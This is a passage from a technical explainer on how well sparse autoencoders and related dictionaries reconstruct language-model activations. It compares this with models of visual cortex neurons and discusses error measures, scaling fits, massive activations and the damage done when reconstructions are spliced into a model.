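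But the test is much easier than predicting a neuron's response to any image. A description passes if its best image lands in the top 5%, even if it predicts nothing about the responses in between. Each description also draws on at most 30 of the 1.2 million photographs. The researchers tested the images on the twins, not the animals, and left out neurons that the twins predicted poorly, which were 16% of those recorded in V1 and 48% in V4. All the models were probably trained on similar photographs, which could make them agree more than they would on unfamiliar images.

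The V1 descriptions mostly mention edge orientation, stripe width and whether the pattern is light on dark or dark on light, terms neuroscientists were already using in the 1960s. The Gabor bank relies on the same properties, with thousands of fitted weights per neuron, and still missed more than half of the explainable variance. A short description in these terms can therefore identify the images that excite a neuron most and still predict little of its response to other images.

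*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) uses a predictive model to divide a mouse neuron's receptive field into a part with a fixed preferred pattern and a part where the pattern can vary. In one analysis, the researchers filled one part with 10,000 natural image patches, left the other part unchanged, and checked how the predicted response varied with how fine the detail was. This summary covers what can change in an image without changing the response, as well as what excites the neuron.

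### Dictionaries began as a theory of V1

Well before their paper on the 85%, Olshausen and Field had proposed their own account of what V1 does. In this account, which Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, set out at length, a small piece of an image is a sum of learned patterns:

image = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + … + remainder

Each φ is a pattern and each a is its strength. Training adjusts the patterns and strengths to keep both the remainder and the total activity small. An SAE has the same objective, with a network's activation in place of the image. When the training images are natural scenes, the learned patterns resemble the striped receptive fields of simple cells.

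The code is "overcomplete", meaning it has more patterns than the image has dimensions. The patterns therefore overlap, and many combinations could produce the same image. The sparsity requirement selects a combination with few active patterns, so each pattern's strength depends on which others are available to account for the image. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, a search for such a combination found the right strengths, but the SAE's single pass did not. Olshausen and Field suggest that this competition between patterns could explain the mild nonlinearity of simple cells. Cadena and colleagues list sparse coding and normalization as possible sources of the deep networks' advantage, but in 2019 nobody had tested how well sparse coding predicts V1 responses to natural images.

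A dictionary therefore differs from a set of tuning curves. Tuning curves describe the brain's existing neurons one at a time. The closest equivalent in a language model is describing its individual neurons, the practice that dictionaries were meant to replace. In the simplest SAEs, each latent still applies a linear filter and then a threshold, like the first two steps of the standard V1 model. But training chooses all the filters together, so that the latents jointly reconstruct the activation.

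Neuroscientists now use sparse autoencoders on brain recordings too. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes one that splits a single neuron's activity into overlapping responses to different events. Applied to dopamine neurons, it separated the response to an event's value from the response to how noticeable the event was.

### What carries over to artificial networks

Several of these researchers compare the two fields directly. Ba treats interpretability as a challenge common to brains and AI because neurons in both can represent several concepts at once. Ba also asks whether the components that sparse autoencoders find are the true ones. Lad and colleagues see a parallel between the debate over whether single brain neurons are interpretable and the debate about superposition. Bertram and colleagues present their study as interpretability research on a model of the brain.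 These comparisons are about goals and methods. The idea that dictionaries might miss as much as V1 models did is a further inference, and differences between the two cases affect it.

An artificial network is much easier to study than V1. If researchers run it twice on the same text, they get the same activations apart from rounding errors. In the notation used for V1, N is zero, so the ceiling on prediction is 100% and none of a dictionary's error is due to noise. Researchers can record every unit, so there is no equivalent of the 60% of V1 cells that Olshausen counted as unsampled. They can also replace any activation with an exact value and observe the effect, and they can test the network on the kind of text it normally processes.

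A language model is in effect its own perfect digital twin, because anyone with the weights can compute how every unit will respond to any text without understanding why. Neuroscientists needed decades to predict half of the explainable variance in V1. Researchers studying language models have perfect prediction from the start, but they still need a description of what the model is computing.

The percentages from the two fields are hard to compare because they measure different tasks. A V1 model has to predict the response of a cell several steps into the visual system from the image alone, while an SAE is given the activation itself and only has to reconstruct it through a sparse code. An SAE that reconstructs 80% of the variance has therefore not done twice as well as a V1 model that predicts 40%. Transcoders are a closer match because they predict a layer's output from its input, but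 they cover only one step at a time. The closest match would be predicting the latents' activity on new text from their written descriptions alone, and researchers have run tests of this kind.

Two of the problems in V1 seem to have counterparts in dictionaries. First, rare features resemble the quiet cells that experimenters passed over. Learning a feature that almost never occurs in the training text does little to reduce the training loss, so a dictionary may never learn it. Unlike a skipped cell, which leaves no trace in the recordings, a missed feature adds to the error term whenever it is active, but the average error would barely change. If a feature occurs on one token in a million, and its squared size equals the average variance of the activations, missing it adds only about 0.0001% to the share of variance missed.

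A description based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly is also like a V1 model based on a narrow set of images, in that it can be right about the strongest responses and wrong about the weaker ones. This may be less serious for latents than for brain cells. Lad and colleagues classed 343 of their 438 V1 neurons as responding to images in a graded way, so the top 15 images show only one end of such a neuron's range of responses. Latents are designed to be inactive on most tokens, which leaves fewer responses for the top examples to misrepresent. A latent's weaker activations can still have a different meaning from its strongest ones, and a description written only from the strongest would not reveal this.

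## Activation variance that a dictionary fails to reconstruct

Because a language model's activations contain no noise, all of a dictionary's error counts as missing. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A dictionary that always output x̄ would have an FVU of 1, and one that reconstructed every activation exactly would have an FVU of 0. "Variance explained" is 1 − FVU.

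The result depends heavily on how one averages across tokens. Suppose the average activation is zero and the text has two tokens. The first activation has a squared length of 100 and a squared reconstruction error of 1, and the second has a squared length of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. The formula above gives 1.5/101, or about 1.5%. Averaging the two tokens' separate ratios, 1% and 50%, gives 25.5%. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) averages the per-token ratios after discarding the most extreme tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) first rescales every activation to the same length.

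In 2024, Anthropic trained dictionaries of three widths on a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Shi and colleagues, each explained at least 65% of the variance, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was at most 35%. More recent open dictionaries have much lower FVUs, mostly because a single direction that is easy to reconstruct dominates the average. Delisle and Tan (2026) trained and released SAEs for a range of open models. On the nine for which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives full figures, the FVU was between 0.04% and 6.7%. When Delisle and Tan left that direction out, the same dictionaries missed between 11% and 33% of the remaining variance.

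### How the error falls as a dictionary grows

Wider dictionaries reconstruct better, and the improvement follows a fairly regular curve. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. Their SAEs keep only the k largest latents on each token, so k sets the sparsity exactly. They trained SAEs of many widths until the error had nearly stopped falling, then fitted this formula, where n is the number of latents:

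FVU = A · n^(−α) + B

The first term is a power law, which shrinks by the same proportion each time n doubles. The second term does not depend on n. All three coefficients depend on k:

A = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k)

α = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

B = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The table shows what the formula gives for two sparsity levels.

| Active latents (k) | Exponent (α) | Constant (B) | FVU, 1 million latents | FVU, 16 million latents |
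|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 19.9% | 35.6% | 29.9% |
| 128 | 0.22 | 17.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |

Allowing more active latents (k) slightly lowers the formula's constant term and makes extra width more useful. But with 128 active latents and a width of 16 million, the constant still makes up about three-quarters of the predicted error. The formula applies only when k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

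Engels and colleagues fitted a curve of the same shape to Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, Shi and colleagues give the fit as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

The width n has to be in single latents. If it were in thousands, a dictionary with 16 thousand latents would have an FVU of 1.3, which is worse than always guessing the average. In single latents, the formula gives sensible values:

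| Width | Part that shrinks | Constant | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 18.6% | 31.1% |
| 131,072 | 6.5% | 18.6% | 25.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3% | 18.6% | 21.9% |

Halving the part that shrinks takes about nine times as many latents. Bringing the total down to 20% would take about 16 million.

### Why the constant is not a proven limit

The constant describes the shape of the curve over the widths that researchers have tried, not the share of the activations that no dictionary could ever capture. Gao and colleagues had expected no constant, because a large enough autoencoder can reconstruct anything. With unlimited latents, one could assign a latent to every possible activation and reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent. Such a dictionary would be useless for interpretation, but it shows that the error can in principle fall to zero.

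Gao and colleagues suggest that activations are a mixture of components, some much more structured than others. The least structured might resemble random noise. They tested this case by training SAEs on Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, about the same as activations from the small language model GPT-2. As SAE width increased, the error fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on the real activations. A tenfold increase in width therefore removes about 45% of the error on GPT-2 but only 9% on noise.

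A component with an exponent of 0.04 would be hard to tell from a constant, because it would shrink by only 15% across the 64-fold range of widths in the table above. It would eventually approach zero, but halving it would take a dictionary about 34 million times as wide. The constant is therefore a fair guide to what wider dictionaries of the same kind will achieve, even if it isn't a true limit. The noise experiment shows only that unstructured data could cause such a bend, and dense or curved structure in the activations could also cause one.

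The size of the constant is also uncertain, because small differences in the measurements change it a lot. For Gemma 2 9B, the fitted values at the smallest and largest widths are 31.1% and 21.9%. A power law with no constant through those two points gives 26.1% at 131,072 latents, only one percentage point above the fit with a constant. But at a billion latents, it falls to about 12%, while the fit with a constant levels off at 19%.

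Incomplete training could produce a bend of this size. If the power law from the first two rows of the table continued without a constant, the widest dictionary would have an FVU of 20.2% instead of 21.9%, so ending training 1.7 points short of its best would flatten the curve this much. Zaher and colleagues note that the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries are the furthest from fully trained. In some cases, the error rose with width, which should not happen if training is complete. Incomplete training can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues needed a constant although they trained their dictionaries close to convergence. However, their estimate of the constant also varies. It was only 0.09 when they fitted error against training compute, which is lower than the formula with n and k gives for any realistic k.

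Nobody can estimate the constant for most layers yet. Zaher and colleagues studied 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, but most layers have dictionaries of only two widths, and two points can't determine a curve with three unknowns. Only six layers had enough widths. For the three of them in the smaller model, the exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 with a constant in the formula and between 0.12 and 0.23 without one. They also found that the error is highest in the middle of the network and that extra width helps more at some layers than others, so a fit at one layer is weak evidence about the rest.

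### Splitting the error term

Engels and colleagues studied the error term itself, to see how much of it follows from the activation in a simple way. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, which left about 247,000 activations. For each dictionary, they looked for the matrix M that best predicts the error from the activation:

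e ≈ Mx + constant

Engels and colleagues fitted M to 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. M predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, averaged over coordinates, depending on the dictionary. It predicted less for dictionaries with more latents or more active latents. They call the predicted part of the error "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

A missing latent can produce linear error. Suppose a network stores two features at right angles, one in coordinate x₁ and the other in x₂, and the dictionary has a latent only for the first. The error is (0, x₂), which the matrix M can reproduce exactly. An encoder's mistakes can produce nonlinear error, as in the earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart. The error there is zero when feature 1 or feature 2 is active alone, but (0, 0.87) when both are active. A matrix that gives zero for each feature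 alone must also give zero for their sum, so no matrix can reproduce this error.

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries got wider, so nearly all of the improvement came from linear error. Engels and colleagues interpret the part that shrinks as "absent features", which narrower dictionaries have not yet learned. They also report that, for one dictionary with about 16 thousand latents, linear and nonlinear error were about equal in size. Combining this with the fitted curve gives a rough breakdown:

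| Part of the error | 16 thousand latents | 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Other linear error | 3% | 3% |
| Nonlinear error | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Total FVU | 31% | 22% |

The middle row depends entirely on the constant in the fit. If the true curve keeps falling, some or all of this error also comes from features that a wider dictionary would learn. The row for nonlinear error is more reliable because, near the middle of the network, that error stayed level over the widths that Engels and colleagues measured. At other layers it fell somewhat with width, though they had fewer dictionaries to test there.

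Three experiments checked whether linear and nonlinear error differ. One measured how well a linear formula predicts the squared length of each. If features are at right angles and each is either on or off, their squared lengths add up, so a linear formula can predict the squared length of any combination. Features of strength 2 and 3, for example, give 4 + 9 = 13. For the whole error term, a linear formula predicted between 70% and 95% of the variation in squared length. It worked less well for nonlinear error than for linear error, which suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer missing features.

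In another experiment, Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each kind of error. The SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for linear error and 59% for nonlinear error, so even linear error does not break down neatly into sparse parts. Automatically written descriptions of the latents were about five percentage points more accurate for linear error. Linear error had the better result on both measures, but the differences are small.

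To measure the effect on the model's predictions, Engels and colleagues' last experiment spliced reconstructions into Gemma 2 9B, then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Adding back either one reduced the loss roughly in proportion to the error's size, though the linear error perhaps reduced it slightly more than expected. The nonlinear error therefore contains information that the model uses in its predictions, so researchers can't dismiss it as noise.

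Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder's single pass with a slower search for a good combination of latents, keeping the same directions and number of active latents. This lowered total FVU by 3 to 5% but left nonlinear error almost unchanged. The encoder weakness shown in the three-direction example is therefore probably not the main source of nonlinear error here, although the search picks latents greedily and could have missed better combinations.

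Wider dictionaries also tend to fail on the same text as narrower ones. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger dictionary's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller dictionary's error by one constant for all tokens. The predictions were accurate, though less so when the two dictionaries differed greatly in size. Both on average and on individual tokens, linear error shrank with width while nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. An overall FVU of 22% can therefore hide passages that every dictionary in the series reconstructs badly.

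### What linear predictability does not show

Adding M's prediction of the error to the reconstruction would lower the FVU but wouldn't explain the error. The added part would have no separate latents to describe, and for Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, M contains almost 13 million numbers.

The two kinds of error also don't correspond exactly to missing features and encoding mistakes. If we delete the latent for feature 3 from the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, the error is zero when feature 1 or feature 2 is active alone, and equals the whole activation when feature 3 is. Because w₃ = −w₁ − w₂, any matrix that gives zero for features 1 and 2 must also give zero for feature 3, so no matrix can reproduce this error. With many features in superposition, missing features could cause some of the nonlinear error in the same way.

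Engels and colleagues tested their method on artificial data where they knew the answer. They treated the output of a real SAE as if it were an activation, hid some of the latents, and added noise. Noise in the activation showed up mostly as linear error that extra latents would not remove (correlation 0.98), and noise in the reconstruction showed up mostly as nonlinear error (correlation 0.90). But the method failed when they built the activations from random directions, even without any noise. The method therefore depends on features being arranged somewhat like SAE latents, and whether they are is part of what researchers want to find out.

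The result that M can predict about half of the error is an average over coordinates, which Shi and colleagues point out is not the same as a share of the total variance. Suppose the error has a variance of 9 in one coordinate and 1 in another, and M predicts 10% of the first and 90% of the second. The average is 50%, but M has predicted only 1.8 of the total variance of 10, or 18%.

SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, by about 10% in Gemma Scope, but this does not explain the results on its own. If M only corrected for length, its prediction would point in the same direction as the activation, and their cosine similarity would be close to 1. The measured similarity was only about 0.5.

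### When one direction holds most of the variance

FVU weights each direction by its variance, and in many language models one direction has nearly all of the variance. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at the first token of a text. They help attention heads attend to a token that carries little information when no other token is relevant.

Delisle and Tan measure this effect with the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most. Let V be the total variance and w the share of it along PC1. The error splits into two parts at right angles, so their squared lengths add:

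‖e‖² = ‖e along PC1‖² + ‖e outside PC1‖²

The variance is wV along PC1 and (1 − w)V outside it. Averaging the equation over tokens and dividing by V gives

FVU = w · FVU(along PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(outside PC1)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 so well that it contributed less than 0.3% of the total error in these experiments. Dropping that term leaves

FVU(outside PC1) ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

The reported FVU therefore understates the error in all directions other than PC1 by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888%, so the factor is about 1/0.00112, or 893. Delisle and Tan directly measured 891.5. The SAE's FVU was 0.00037, so it explained 99.96% of the variance overall, but it missed 0.00037/0.00112, or 33%, of the variance outside PC1.

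The table shows six of the nine models. The last column gives the result of the paper's correction, which removes PC1 from the activation before passing the activation to the SAE, then adds PC1 back to the SAE's output.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Outside PC1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
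| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

Of the six SAEs, Qwen's has the best ordinary FVU and Gemma-2-9B's has the worst, but Qwen's is the worst at reconstructing the variance outside PC1. These SAEs are fairly narrow, with at most 16,384 latents, and Delisle and Tan trained and tested them on Wikipedia articles. The percentages could differ for wider dictionaries or more varied text.

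The correction reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% for Qwen but by less than 5% for every other model. Without the correction, an SAE uses many latents to represent PC1. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B pointed partly along PC1. On ordinary tokens, about 27 of the 64 still did in Qwen, compared with fewer than three in the other two models, so removing PC1 frees far more latents in Qwen. The corrected SAE gets one extra number per token, the strength of PC1, but Qwen kept 99% of its improvement when Delisle and Tan removed one latent to compensate. Even with the correction, the SAEs for the nine models failed to reconstruct between 11% and 28% of the variance outside PC1.

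The correction improved the reliability of individual latents more. Many different groups of latents can add up to the same PC1 component, and SAEs trained from different random starting points find different groups. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In the affected models, only 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 had a close match in another training run. The correction raised this range to 73% to 99.5%. But across all latents, the share with a match stayed between 44% and 68%, so PC1 accounts for the instability of the top-ranked latents but not for most of the instability among the rest.

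How much this problem affects other published dictionaries depends on how their makers prepared the activations. For Qwen Scope, a 2026 collection for Qwen models, the median FVU outside PC1 was 98.8 times the ordinary FVU. The ratio fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, as the makers of Qwen Scope had done in training. The median ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, and between 1.02 and 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, the similar Llama Scope collection and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. The problem therefore probably has little effect on the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to Gemma Scope, especially since they left out the first 200 tokens of each passage.

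The model needs PC1 for attention, so FVU outside PC1 is not simply a corrected version of FVU. Both measures weight directions by variance, and changing the weights can change which dictionary looks better. Delisle and Tan also rescaled Qwen's activations to make their variance more even across directions. This reduced the error outside PC1 by 39%, slightly more than their own correction did in the same comparison, but made ordinary FVU 2.4 times as large.

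## Behaviour lost when the reconstruction replaces the activation

Replacing an activation with a dictionary's reconstruction can damage a network's predictions even when the reconstruction misses little of the variance, because later layers may depend on the missing part. Researchers measure this damage by splicing. They run the network up to the chosen layer, replace the activation there with the reconstruction, usually at every token, run the remaining layers as normal, and compare the predictions with the original ones.

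When researchers replace the residual stream with its reconstruction at every token, the later layers lose everything the dictionary missed. Replacing only the output of a single attention block or MLP usually does less damage, because the rest of the residual stream still reaches the later layers.

### Three ways to score a splice

The simplest score is the rise in cross-entropy loss. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this loss over a body of text with and without the splice, then subtract the average without it from the average with it.

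This score can miss changes in the predictions, because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the original network gives "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.4 and "milk" 0.1, while the spliced network gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the next word is "tea", the loss is 0.69 both times. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

KL = sum over all tokens of P · ln(P/Q)

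Here P is a token's original probability and Q is its probability after splicing. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.4 · ln 4 + 0.1 · ln 0.25, or about 0.42. It is zero only if every probability stays the same.

Many papers instead report loss recovered, which compares the splice with knocking out the activation altogether:

loss recovered = (knockout loss − spliced loss) / (knockout loss − original loss)

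As in the earlier example, the score depends on the choice of knockout. If the original loss is 3.0 and the spliced loss is 3.3, the two usual choices give:

| Knockout | Knockout loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Set the activation to zero | 13.0 | 9.7/10.0 = 97% |
| Set the activation to its average | 6.0 | 2.7/3.0 = 90% |

A knockout loss of 13.0 is worse than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8. Almost any reconstruction looks good against this weak baseline. A splice that raised the loss to 5.0 would score 80% against the zero baseline but only 33% against the average baseline. Both baselines are in use. Shi and colleagues note that SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, sets the activation to zero, while Makelov and colleagues argue for using the average.

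All three scores also depend on the test text. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Anders and Bloom in which SAEs trained on texts of one length did not generalize to longer texts.

### Lost loss as training compute

Even an exact rise in loss is hard to interpret. Is 0.3 a lot? Gao and colleagues suggest converting it into training compute, by asking how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model with the same loss as the spliced one. The conversion requires a curve that relates loss to compute for models of the same family. Suppose the curve is

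loss = 3.0 · c^(−0.05)

where c is the training compute as a fraction of what the original model used. Setting the loss to 3.3 gives c = 1.1^(−20), or about 0.15. The splice that recovered 97% or 90% of the loss has therefore made the model only as good as one trained with 15% of the compute. The result is sensitive to the slope of the curve. With an exponent of −0.1 instead of −0.05, the same splice would correspond to 39%.

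When Gao and colleagues spliced a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Measured against a baseline that sets the activation to zero, the same splice recovered 98.2% of the loss. Neither number is the share of GPT-4's computation that the SAE captured. Loss falls slowly with compute, so the last 90% of the compute brings a fairly small improvement. On the invented curve above, training without it raises the loss by only 12%. The spliced model may also fail in different places from a model trained with less compute. The GPT-4 result dates from 2024 and covers one late layer and texts of 64 tokens, so it may not hold for more recent dictionaries.

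Task accuracy is another way to make the damage concrete. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, spliced an SAE into layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, close to the output, and ran three multiple-choice tests of common sense:

| Test | Chance | Original | Spliced | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 63.4% | 58.2% | 14% |
| PIQA | 50% | 80.4% | 76.2% | 14% |
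| WinoGrande | 50% | 70.5% | 61.9% | 42% |

The damage was three times as large on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to. Part of the damage comes from the test conditions, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed 64 active latents per token in an SAE that its makers had trained with 192.

### Dictionary errors and random errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2's residual stream with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions did more damage, as Engels and colleagues report. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstructions as for the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the output of the attention parts, which is only one contribution to the residual stream, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

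Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for the gap. Correcting for the reconstructions' reduced length did not remove it. Errors on many tokens reinforcing each other could not fully explain it either, because the gap was still more than twofold when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random error, while others did far more, and Gurnee found no obvious pattern in which tokens were affected.

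However, an SAE's error can easily do more damage than a random error of the same size. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. If later layers responded to only 50 of them, a random error would have about 6.5% of its squared length in those 50. An error made up of missing features would have a much larger share there, because features are by definition things the network represents. If that share were half, it would be almost eight times the random error's. A gap like Gurnee's could therefore arise even if SAEs were no worse than other approximations. A fairer comparison would use random errors distributed across directions as real activations are. Gurnee's result still shows that two errors of the same size can do very different amounts of damage, so FVU alone is a poor guide to lost behaviour.

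Another researcher repeated part of the experiment and got the opposite result at GPT-2's first attention layer, where random changes did more damage than the SAE. They suggested that SAEs might do less damage than random changes when errors are large and more when errors are small.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

The damage from a splice also depends on how much later layers amplify the error. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal spliced SAEs into Llama-3-8B at eight different layers and, at each later layer, compared the predictions read from the original and altered activations. For splices at layers 4 and 8, the divergence grew sharply within one or two layers and ended above 11 bits. For splices at layers 24, 28 and 30, it started lower and barely grew. The late splices therefore did less damage both because the reconstructions were better and because later layers amplified the errors less.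 The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2.

Explaining a whole network would require dictionaries at many layers at once. If researchers splice two layers, the second dictionary receives an activation that the first splice has already changed:

total error at the second layer = change inherited from the first splice + second dictionary's own error

If both parts have length 1, their sum has length 2 when they point the same way, about 1.4 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite. The second dictionary also has to reconstruct an activation unlike those it learned from. The damage from two splices can therefore be larger or smaller than the sum of the damage from each alone.

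There is some evidence that errors at different layers coincide. In Gurnee's data, tokens with an unusually large gap at one layer tended to have unusually large gaps at other layers too. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Marks and colleagues in which removing the residual-stream error terms from a circuit severely disrupted the model's behaviour.

### Training a dictionary on the network's output

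For a small error e, the change in the network's output is approximately

change in output ≈ Je

where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of each output to each coordinate of the activation. Ordinary SAE training reduces the length of e and ignores J. An error along a direction that has no effect on the output costs as much as an equally long error along one that matters a great deal.

The variance an SAE explains and the behaviour it preserves can improve together. When Gao and colleagues widened their SAEs while keeping the number of active latents fixed, the rise in loss followed a power law in the reconstruction error. But SAEs of different designs raised the loss by different amounts, even with equal reconstruction error.

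Braun and colleagues changed what the SAE learns to do. They trained three kinds of SAE on GPT-2's residual stream, each with a sparsity penalty:

- An ordinary SAE minimises the squared reconstruction error.
- An end-to-end SAE minimises the KL divergence between the original and spliced outputs.
- An end-to-end SAE with downstream reconstruction also minimises the squared differences that the splice causes in the activations of later layers.

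The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 that raise the loss by similar amounts. GPT-2's original loss on the test text was 3.14. "Latents in use" excludes latents that never fired on a sample of 500,000 tokens.

| SAE | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69 | 26,000 | about 0.14 |
| End-to-end | 28 | 22,000 | about 0.14 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 37 | 15,000 | about 0.12 |

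The ordinary SAE needs about twice as many active latents as the end-to-end SAEs to preserve the same behaviour. With the same number of active latents, both end-to-end designs caused less than 45% of the increase in loss that the ordinary SAE did. Braun and colleagues also tried giving the ordinary SAE a wider dictionary or twice as much training data, but neither made a noticeable difference. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

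An ordinary SAE can use hundreds of latents to represent a direction that barely affects the network's output. At one layer of GPT-2, it used 593 latents for the direction along which activations varied most, while an end-to-end SAE used two. Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's value along this direction with the value from other text. According to Shi and colleagues, this had almost no effect on the output after the first token. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations took up most of an SAE's active latents, which suggests that other networks have the same problem.

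Training on the output has a drawback, because a network may be able to reach the same output in more than one way. The plain end-to-end SAE preserved GPT-2's predictions but changed the activations at later layers much more than the ordinary SAE did. Plain end-to-end SAEs also learned quite different latents when trained from different random starting points. They may use later layers in ways the original network does not. Adding downstream reconstruction largely fixed both problems, and automated tests rated the resulting latents at least as easy to describe as the ordinary SAE's.

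A splicing score is also weaker evidence when the SAE was trained to improve it. Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to train for this directly. But the plain end-to-end SAE shows that a good score doesn't guarantee that the network still computes its output the same way.

### A small component with a large effect

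The Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) separates variance from behaviour in a different way, by starting from the directions that affect the output. Its main idea comes from a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's information is available to many processes at once, and that this is the part people can report and reason with. The researchers looked for something with a similar role in Anthropic's Claude models.

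The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation affects the network's final layer, at the same token and every later one. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts gives one matrix J for each layer. Multiplying J by the network's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. For example, moving an activation along the "soccer" direction makes the model more likely, on average across many contexts, to output "soccer" at some point.

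These J-lens vectors outnumber the dimensions, so combining enough of them could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, and only with positive strengths. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space.

To find out how much of a concept lies in the J-space, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept. They recorded the activation just before the reply and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into two parts:

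concept vector = best combination of 16 J-lens vectors + remainder

The J-space part typically contained only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

To test behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues prompted the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every token, they swapped the representation of the model's choice for that of another item that was not already among its ten most likely answers. They counted a swap as successful if the new item reached the top five.

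| What the researchers swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| The two items' J-lens vectors | 88% |
| The J-space parts of their concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainders | 5% |

Swapping the remainders had no effect when the J-lens directions were also held at their original values. The few swaps that had worked without this constraint did so because later layers copied the concept back into the J-space.

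Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every change to the same length, so the 59% and 5% figures compare the effect of each part per unit of length. The remainder is naturally almost four times as long as the J-space part. In a related experiment, the researchers added a concept to the activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The remainder rarely led the model to name the concept, even at several times the strength, which makes it less likely that size explains the difference.

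The method also partly guarantees this result, because the J-lens picks out directions that make the model say particular words, and the test measures whether the model says a particular word. Other behaviour can depend on the rest of the activation. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in a language such as Spanish and swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still identify a French sentence as out of place. The same information therefore seems to affect different behaviours by different routes, only some of which go through the J-space.

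Most tokens in ordinary text may not need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors from each activation across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Most predictions on ordinary text changed little, and scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification fell little. But accuracy on questions that require combining two facts fell almost to zero when the vectors were removed over the widest range of layers. On several other tasks, including translation and summarisation, Sonnet 4.5 with the vectors removed scored well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. A dictionary that damaged this kind of reasoning could therefore still score well on average loss when its reconstruction is spliced in, especially if most of the test text was easy to predict.

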